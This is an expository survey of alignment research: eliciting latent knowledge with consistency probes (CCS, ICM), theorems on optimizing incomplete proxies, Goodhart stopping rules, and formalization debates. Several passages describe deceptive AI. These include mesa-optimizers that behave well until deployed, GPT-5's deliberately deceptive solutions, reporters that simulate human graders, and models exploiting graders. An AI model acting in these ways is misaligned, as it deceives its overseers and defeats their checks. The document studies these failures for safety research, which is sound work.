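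The remaining disagreement is about how reliable world models can become. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof then supports an overall limit of only about 1 percent, and a better verifier can't lower that limit. Dickson's objection is strongest for biology and human society, where models are often wrong, and weaker for engineered systems with well-understood physics. For instance, some of the competition problems check whether a network's plans for an electricity grid stay close to the laws of power flow and the limits of the equipment. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69 of these in 2025.

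Even simple physical systems can have this problem. Another set of competition problems concerns the stability of a small drone controlled by a neural network. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a second neural network that approximates them. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in 2025, but its proofs apply to this approximation. Extending them to a real drone would require a bound on the approximation error and measurements showing that the original equations are accurate enough.

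AI is already making verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The competition can score such a tool automatically because every problem comes with a network and a precise specification. A world model, by contrast, has to be tested against the real world, and the least data is available on the rare disasters that matter most.

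## Finding what a model knows by requiring consistent answers

Reward models, permissions and verifiers all rely on people to say which results are acceptable. Sometimes people can't tell, but the model may contain information that would settle the question. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of a model when nobody can check its answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem using the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because the actions include tampering with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond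 is still there.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. It has to be trained on questions that people can answer, such as questions about clumsy tampering. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would have the same training loss if people answered every training question correctly. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own representation of the vault into an answer. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator has the lower loss, because only it reproduces those mistakes.

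In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable, so a model with a broken thermometer can be honest and wrong. Suppose the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training method that doesn't distinguish between models that behave optimally in training may then produce one that predicts the graders' verdicts instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information besides behavior, such as the network's internal activations.

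### Two conditions on a probe

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a network's internal activations and doesn't need to be given correct answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model processes both, and CCS records its activations φ, the numbers that one of its layers computes. From each "Yes" statement's activations, CCS subtracts the average for all "Yes" statements, and it does the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't separate the two groups. It then fits a probe, a small function that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true:

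p = sigmoid(θ·φ + b)

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, training picks the θ and b that minimize the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, in brackets, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The confidence term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
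|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why confidence isn't enough by itself, since a probe that rejected every statement would have no confidence loss.

This problem is not convex. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of zero, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times and keep the version with the lowest loss. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of statements is the true one. In their tests, they report the better of the two possible accuracies. They note that conjunctions could settle this in principle. If A and B come from different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false too, and the group that the probe puts it in is the false one.

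The experiments covered ten datasets and six language models, including T5 and GPT-J. One model had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts full of wrong answers. These lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model was still right 83.8 percent of the time. The prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so this result comes from a single model.

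### Other features that meet the conditions

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be used to satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could accept "Yes" when the question contains a digit and "No" when it doesn't:

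| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats fish? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe has the lowest possible loss but is right half of the time, and swapping its two groups doesn't improve its accuracy. Any feature that some questions have and others lack also gives a probe with zero loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the confidence term is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose h, all with zero loss. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since many rewards can fit the same behavior.

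A real probe is less flexible, because it has to compute its answer from a weighted sum of activations. The theorem therefore shows that the loss doesn't favor truth over other features, but not that CCS will find a useless one. The feature it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion for the current example, but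 earlier examples showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answer on companies, while doing well on other topics.

These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the film-review test might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Either way, it doesn't detect the right answer. They also found that CCS mostly agrees with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the data vary most and doesn't use the consistency condition. This suggests that the condition contributes little to CCS's accuracy.

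Burns argued in 2022 that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many groups and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs would pass a consistency test.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, which can remove a distracting feature such as Alice's opinion. But the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Correct labels help more. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the right answer, and the best method was logistic regression, which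 learns from labels. ELK, however, concerns questions for which nobody has correct labels.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds a stronger condition than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of true-or-false labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. The score of a set is

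α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the probability that a pretrained language model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ when its prompt contains the rest of the set. The contradictions come from simple rules. For instance, two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct.

One of their illustrations has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose the model's probabilities are as follows, and each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order, as in their formula:

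| Claims labeled true | Probability of each label | Contradictions | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −21 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.7 | 0 | −1.4 | −71 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.4 | 0 | −3.7 | −183 |
| All four claims | 0.95 | 4 | −4.2 | −14 |

Labeling everything true makes each label very predictable and gets the best score at α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with. They report that maximizing the score alone leaves many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

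Finding the best labels is an integer program with one 0-or-1 variable per example. A thousand examples have about 10³⁰¹ possible labelings, and computing each score requires running a language model many times. ICM therefore uses a search based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
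2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent options for that pair and choose the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

T falls from 10 at the start to about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 falls from 61 percent to 2 percent. The search can correct early mistakes, but it is not guaranteed to find the best labels.

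Wen and colleagues then taught Llama models each task using labels from different sources. The table gives the resulting accuracy, along with that of a CCS probe:

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.2% | 53.0% |
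| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

On the Alpaca task, labels from crowdworkers led to 65.5 percent accuracy. The blogging task is closest to the situation ELK addresses, because the model is much better at it than people are. Five human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time on that task.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of human labels.

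ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model couldn't infer this preference from the examples. Long inputs are another limitation, because the basic algorithm has to fit many examples into one prompt.

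### How much coherence contributes

Simpler methods can achieve most of ICM's gains. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that just putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples, and making them consistent, closed 83 to 100 percent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what the task is. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000 raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the labels were correct. The unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and in most cases not at all.

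They also found that the TruthfulQA result depends on leaked information, because the consistency rule required two answers to share a label exactly when their correct labels matched. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidates include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the rule forces the model to label them all true or all false, so a model that rejects London must also reject Saint Petersburg. The 90.9 percent in the table is therefore not a purely unsupervised result.

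Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to locate it.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherence helps. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model, which is closely related to ICM's score. Coherent answers take few bits to describe, and statistical learning theory says that simple descriptions generalize better. Their guarantee covers a method that balances coherence against agreement with N known answers. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

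1 − √( (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ),

where G is roughly twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones. The correct answers then take 152 bits. With 1,000 known answers and 95 percent confidence, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 21 percent, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for why coherence works without any known answers.

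One of their own examples, about which sauces someone uses for burgers and for fries, also shows that the most coherent answers needn't be the best guesses. Mayonnaise for both has a probability of 30 percent, and four other combinations, including mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries, have 17.5 percent each. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent answer. But mustard on the burger has a total probability of 35 percent, and so does ketchup on the fries. Guessing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise twice.

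A conspiracy theory can be coherent too, but Qiu and colleagues argue that most coherent falsehoods score poorly because the pretrained model has learned from so much factual text. In one test, a tiny model rated GPT-5's deliberately deceptive math solutions as more plausible than honest ones when it saw each solution alone, but as less coherent with solutions to related problems. This is encouraging, though GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a system trained to avoid detection might write more coherent ones. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know whether these signals identify a single right set of answers. They also found that coherence can be over-optimized. When a small Llama model revised its answers to math problems over 40 rounds, accuracy started at 25 percent, peaked at an average of 46 percent and ended at 36 percent.

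### When truth is not the most salient feature

Most benchmarks for these methods are unusually favorable. They have about as many true statements as false ones, a clear answer to every question and no distracting feature more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removes these advantages one at a time and tests several methods, including CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly reuses the model's own predictions.

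When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two math solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could label statements by politicians and other public figures as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly every method produced labels that matched whether the statement leaned left or right better than whether it was correct. The model did represent truth, but less saliently than political leaning.

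Real data can also be lopsided. A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have safe code to learn from. This is a particular problem for CCS because it subtracts the averages, which makes the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations sum to zero across the training questions. No probe can then favor "Yes" on all of them, even if "Yes" is always correct. When at least 99 percent of the training scripts were safe, no unsupervised method had more than a 75 percent chance of ranking a random safe script above a random malicious one. A probe trained on labeled number comparisons reached 87 percent with a large model but only 67 percent with a smaller one.

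Some questions have no factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. Combining several probes, or adding some labeled easy examples, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The greatest danger is that a method can find the wrong feature without anyone noticing, because people need these methods most when they have no correct answers to check against.

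### From consistent answers to beliefs

Even perfect accuracy on a benchmark wouldn't show that a method reports what the model believes, because researchers grade these methods on questions people can already answer, where the direct translator and the human simulator agree. Requiring consistency may not rule out the human simulator either, because a well-informed person's judgments also reverse when a statement is negated, and a model can predict one such judgment from others. If well-informed people share a mistake, the mistaken answers may be more coherent than the correct ones. In the blogging experiment, ICM did much better than the human annotators, which is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. But researchers could check that result because the bloggers had stated their gender, and it doesn't show that the same would happen on questions nobody can answer.

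It is also unclear what counts as the model's belief. To define honesty precisely, Friedl and colleagues assume that the model has a single picture of the world, made up of the same variables that people use. A language model may instead contain many pictures, one for each kind of writer it can imitate, and the consistency conditions don't determine which is its own. Its concepts may also fail to match human ones. If nothing in the vault AI's calculations corresponds to "the diamond", someone must decide what the question means before even an honest reporter can answer it.

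## General results on imperfect objectives and the dispute over formalizing

Learned rewards, lists of permissions, cost limits and coherence scores are all proxies for something people care about but can't write down. Some mathematical results apply to many kinds of proxy because they assume little more than a mismatch between the proxy and the true objective.

### When the proxy leaves something out

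Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot must eventually reduce one attribute to increase another.

Suppose a school cares equally about exam results, x, and its pupils' interest in the subject, y, so its true utility is x + y. Reaching these levels costs 2ˣ + 2ʸ, and the budget is 20. The numbers come from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, where the two goods are happiness and beauty. Interest is hard to measure, so the school maximizes exam results alone:

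| What the school does | Exam results | Interest | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts here, with 4 units of budget unspent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spends the rest on exams | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Moves money from interest to exams | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Moves more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Moves all it can | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step helps because it uses spare money. After that, each gain in exam results is smaller than the loss of interest it requires. The best plan would have produced 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64.

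Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the objective includes, users eventually end up worse off than at the start.

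How much worse the outcome gets depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If pupils could come to hate the subject, with an interest level of −10, the school would accept this to raise exam results from 4.25 to 4.32, and its utility would be −5.7. The main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that the state can't keep changing in one direction forever without exhausting resources or falling below that level of utility.

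Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't show that a given proxy will do harm, since the omitted attributes may be unable to fall far enough. A school that starts with 2 of each has a utility of 4, and maximizing exam results raises it to 4.25. The condition also excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, although a proxy can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacements:

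- Minimal Balance: every best attainable state has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to a best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

The school that starts with 3 of each meets both conditions, while the one that starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance. These conditions are easier to judge in a particular case than compactness is. However, requiring Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the condition is that minimizing the omitted attribute would be bad, and the theorem adds only that the attribute will be minimized. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

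Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to prevent the loss. The robot could leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues' household robot does with features it has no permission to change. Or the person could keep revising the proxy. Under standard assumptions of diminishing returns, this process converges to the best attainable state if each new proxy includes the attributes on which extra resources do the most and the least good, and the robot holds the others fixed. Neth replies that someone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever outcomes start getting worse, but this is also difficult if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

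### The geometry of Goodhart's law

A proxy that omits nothing can still fail by weighting things wrongly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the discounted visits from the planning program to explain when this happens. The visits that policies can achieve form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this region, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction.

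Suppose someone in a fenced field tries to get as far north as possible (the proxy), when the true objective is to get as far northeast as possible. Every 100 meters they walk north takes them 71 meters further northeast. When they reach a fence, they follow it in whichever direction still leads north. If the fence runs 63 degrees west of north, every 100 meters along it takes them 45 meters further north but reduces their progress northeast by 31 meters, so the proxy rises while the true objective falls. If the fence runs only 27 degrees west of north, every 100 meters along it still takes them 31 meters further northeast.

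Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the steepest path, the proxy grows more slowly after each new boundary. Each boundary turns the path further from the direction in which the proxy would rise fastest, so the true objective becomes more likely to fall the longer optimization continues.

They use this geometry to derive a stopping rule. The designer has to supply an angle θ such that the true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it may be as much as φ + θ away from the true one. Moving more than 90 degrees away from a goal loses ground, so the rule is to stop once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. In terms of quantities that the designer can measure, this means stopping when

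(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

With θ = 45 degrees, the walker follows the 27-degree fence but stops at the 63-degree one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward never falls before the walker stops. They also prove that no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case, as long as the proxy's gains keep shrinking along the path.

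The guarantee can mean giving up a lot of progress. If the true goal lies northwest, which is also within 45 degrees of north, following the steeper fence would have brought the walker 95 meters closer for every 100 meters walked.

In experiments with small simulated environments and randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. These results show that a wrong objective often does no worse under heavy optimization than under light optimization, but the 19.3 percent is not an estimate for real systems, whose designers don't choose proxies at random. The rule also depends on the angle θ, which is a fact about the unknown true reward. If the designer picks too small an angle, the guarantee no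 longer holds.

### When training does not satisfy the objective

The results on omitted attributes assume that the system pushes its proxy as high as it can go. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that training produces such a system the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it is almost always false. They divide the shortfall into three errors. Suppose the lowest possible average loss on a task is 2:

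| Source of error | Loss | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation: no network of the chosen size can represent the ideal solution | 3 | 1 |
| Estimation: the training data are only a sample of the situations that matter | 5 | 2 |
| Optimization: training stops before finding the best fit to the data | 6 | 1 |

The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero. Estimation error is the most worrying because limited data change the objective, as when a cow detector is trained only on images of cows on grass.

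Maier and colleagues combine this with the difficulty of specifying goals and with results on heavy-tailed errors. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so developers need a principled limit on it, such as stopping early or restricting the size of the model. The argument establishes that developers won't get exactly what they want, but it is less convincing about how much harm will result. The cited theorems cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues offer only a plausibility argument that general-purpose AI falls into the bad case. They also don't say how to set the limit. Stopping early, one remedy for a bad proxy, adds to the optimization error, so the model falls further short of its stated objective.

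A trained network may not maximize the objective it was trained on. A linear program defines its solution, and anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting the numbers back in. Training, however, produces a network that scored well on certain examples, and if it has learned to pursue goals, they could be any goals that led to those scores. A trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal is called a mesa-optimizer. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that matches people's intentions, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the network's learned goals to match that objective.

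*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, explains why training might select a mesa-optimizer with harmful goals. A large enough space of possible networks contains some of these mesa-optimizers, and training selects the few networks that score very well. A harmful mesa-optimizer can score very well, for instance by behaving as people want until it is in use, and no known general argument shows that training won't select one.

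Preferring simple models may not rule out harmful ones. A harmful model needs goals and a way of planning in addition to its knowledge of the world, but a model that predicts human behavior already has to represent both, so adding harmful goals might require very little extra complexity. Limiting computation may not help either, because a system that runs for years could spread a harmful calculation over that time. High average accuracy is also not enough, because a model that errs only once in a million decisions might make that error at the worst possible moment.

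This gap in what anyone can prove doesn't show that harmful mesa-optimizers are likely. In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo objected that we need some positive reason to expect them before ruling them out becomes a priority. The post's author conceded the point and offered the steps above as that reason.

### What formalizing makes possible

Researchers disagree about whether more mathematics is the right response to these problems. The exchange about omitted attributes shows one benefit of formalizing. Because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stated their condition exactly, Neth could identify the utility functions it excludes and propose different conditions. This would be harder with an adage such as Goodhart's law.

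A precise proposal also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* examines an algorithm by Michael Cohen that, like the pessimistic imitator, keeps a set of hypotheses about a person and asks for help when they disagree. If at least one hypothesis is harmless and always at least as accurate as the rest, harmful hypotheses can't control what the system does. The post accepts this reasoning but doubts the assumption, because even a very good hypothesis will sometimes predict badly by chance and be dropped. It adds that harmful hypotheses can still affect when the system asks for help. Cohen replied that a hypothesis can do this only once before the system discards it, which leaves little room for harm. The exchange did not end in agreement, but it narrowed the dispute to a few assumptions that others can examine.

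Formal definitions also make it possible to prove that something can't be done, for example that no Markov reward expresses the road-inspection task, or that behavior alone can't separate a person's values from their biases. Such proofs can spare researchers years of work on a hopeless approach, as long as they remember what the proofs assume. The road-inspection proof, for instance, no longer applies once one fact is added to the state.

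In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth makes the stronger argument that a safe target needs the right mathematical definition of a concept, which he calls its "True Name", because strong optimization will find any difference between the concept and a proxy. One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the mutual information between a secret and a message is exactly zero, even an unlimited intellect can't learn anything about the secret from the message. A precise definition can still be a poor proxy, as "number of clicks" is for what readers value.

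Wentworth doesn't require the definition to match human wishes exactly. If a proxy is within 1 point of true utility for every option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2 points worse than the best one. This bound also limits what follows from Maier and colleagues' argument, because an inevitable error can still be harmless if it is small for every option. The danger comes from proxies that are accurate on familiar options and badly wrong on others.

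Mutual information is an encouraging example, but it describes communication, not human values. Nobody has found a comparable definition of harm or honesty, and Wentworth's argument doesn't show that one exists. Even the right definition can be hard to use, because two physical systems that can affect each other will rarely have exactly zero mutual information.

Less ambitious measures are already useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and outperformed ideas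 from experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

A benchmark score lets agents try many ideas and discard the bad ones without waiting for a person to judge them. It is also a proxy, so the agents could have found methods that improved only the score. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. This result is good evidence that measurable targets can lead to real progress, but only for failures that researchers can already measure well.

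### What definitions leave behind

Critics reply that the most important problems may not have good measures, and that success on problems that do will draw attention away from them. Neural network verification gives this worry some support. Much of that work concerns small changes to an image's pixels, which are easy to describe with inequalities but are few people's main fear about AI. Defenders can answer that the same tools now check rules for avoiding aircraft collisions and operating electricity grids. Starting with a tractable problem is reasonable if the methods later extend to the ones that matter.

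Ngo argues that qualitative understanding has to come before quantitative work, and that formal methods would help little with writing a constitution for a new country or understanding human psychology. Since researchers know very little about mesa-optimizers, Ngo would concentrate on qualitative work first. The reply was that some formal problems are already worth attempting, and that the most interesting informal work is the kind that leads toward formal work. By its own account, the post only gestures at a "cloud of possible formal versions" of inner alignment. These range from ordinary accuracy on new data to whether a network contains an explicit representation of its goals, and a network could pass one of these tests and fail another.

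The participants disagreed about what "inner alignment" covers. In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that most supposed inner alignment failures are really failures to specify the objective. He said an objective has no meaning apart from the data, because swapping the "true" and "false" labels in a dataset has exactly the same effect as swapping them in the loss function. On this view, inner alignment covers only cases in which a harmful part of the model exploits an imperfect search. The post and Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term, use it for any case in which training fills in missing information with unwanted goals. Defenders of formalizing can say that the debate revealed an existing ambiguity, but researchers can also spend a lot of time arguing over whose definition is right. It may be more productive to choose one definition, see what follows from it, and rename the result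 if it turns out to concern something else.

Critics in fairness research have objected to what formal problems leave out. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) discusses software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its scores may satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness, but the outcome can still be unfair if judges follow the software's advice in some cases and ignore it in others. The paper also argues that no formula can settle what fairness means, because fairness depends on procedure and context and remains open to dispute.

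One answer is to model more of the system, such as how judges respond to the scores. This can fix a particular omission, although any larger model will still leave something out. Another answer is that a formula gives people something definite to contest. Defendants can challenge a published fairness criterion more easily than an unstated habit of mind. This helps only if institutions let them make the challenge, which is close to what Selbst and colleagues want researchers to consider.

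*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the usual choice of what to formalize, arguing that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, that some values may have no common scale, and that maximizing expected utility is not the only rational way to choose. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. For example, a good medical assistant would follow the standards of its role even when a patient would prefer flattery. This is a strong objection to using a single reward but a weaker one to using mathematics in general, because constraints, multiple rewards and incomplete rankings are also formal, and some of them can represent values that have no common scale. Whether or not the negotiated standards are formalized, someone would still have to decide how they apply to a particular case.

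Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues that developers may not need an objective that is safe to maximize. Suppose they want a system that makes diamonds. If training teaches it to seek high evaluations of its plans, it will look for plans that fool the evaluator, so the evaluator has to be impossible to fool. Turner would rather have a system that cares about diamonds. He sees a loss function as a tool for shaping a network, and thinks it doesn't have to describe the intended goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to resemble the statue. He points out that people acquired their values without learning to maximize any perfect scoring rule.

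If Turner is right, some of the theorems about maximizing a proxy concern a kind of system that nobody needs to build. But developers would still have to know which values a given training process will produce, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* identifies the lack of this knowledge as the core of the problem. Turner's view therefore still requires a theory, but one that describes the effects of training rather than the ideal objective.

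Some developers already state their intentions in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company's models should behave and relies on their judgment in cases its instructions don't cover. Prose can express exceptions and competing considerations that are hard to write as a reward, and people without mathematical training can read and criticize it. However, nobody can prove that a network follows a document whose key terms have no exact meaning. To train or test a model on such a document, developers also need a way to decide whether a response complies with it. If they use human or AI graders, the grades are a proxy for compliance, and a model trained to maximize them can exploit the graders' mistakes.
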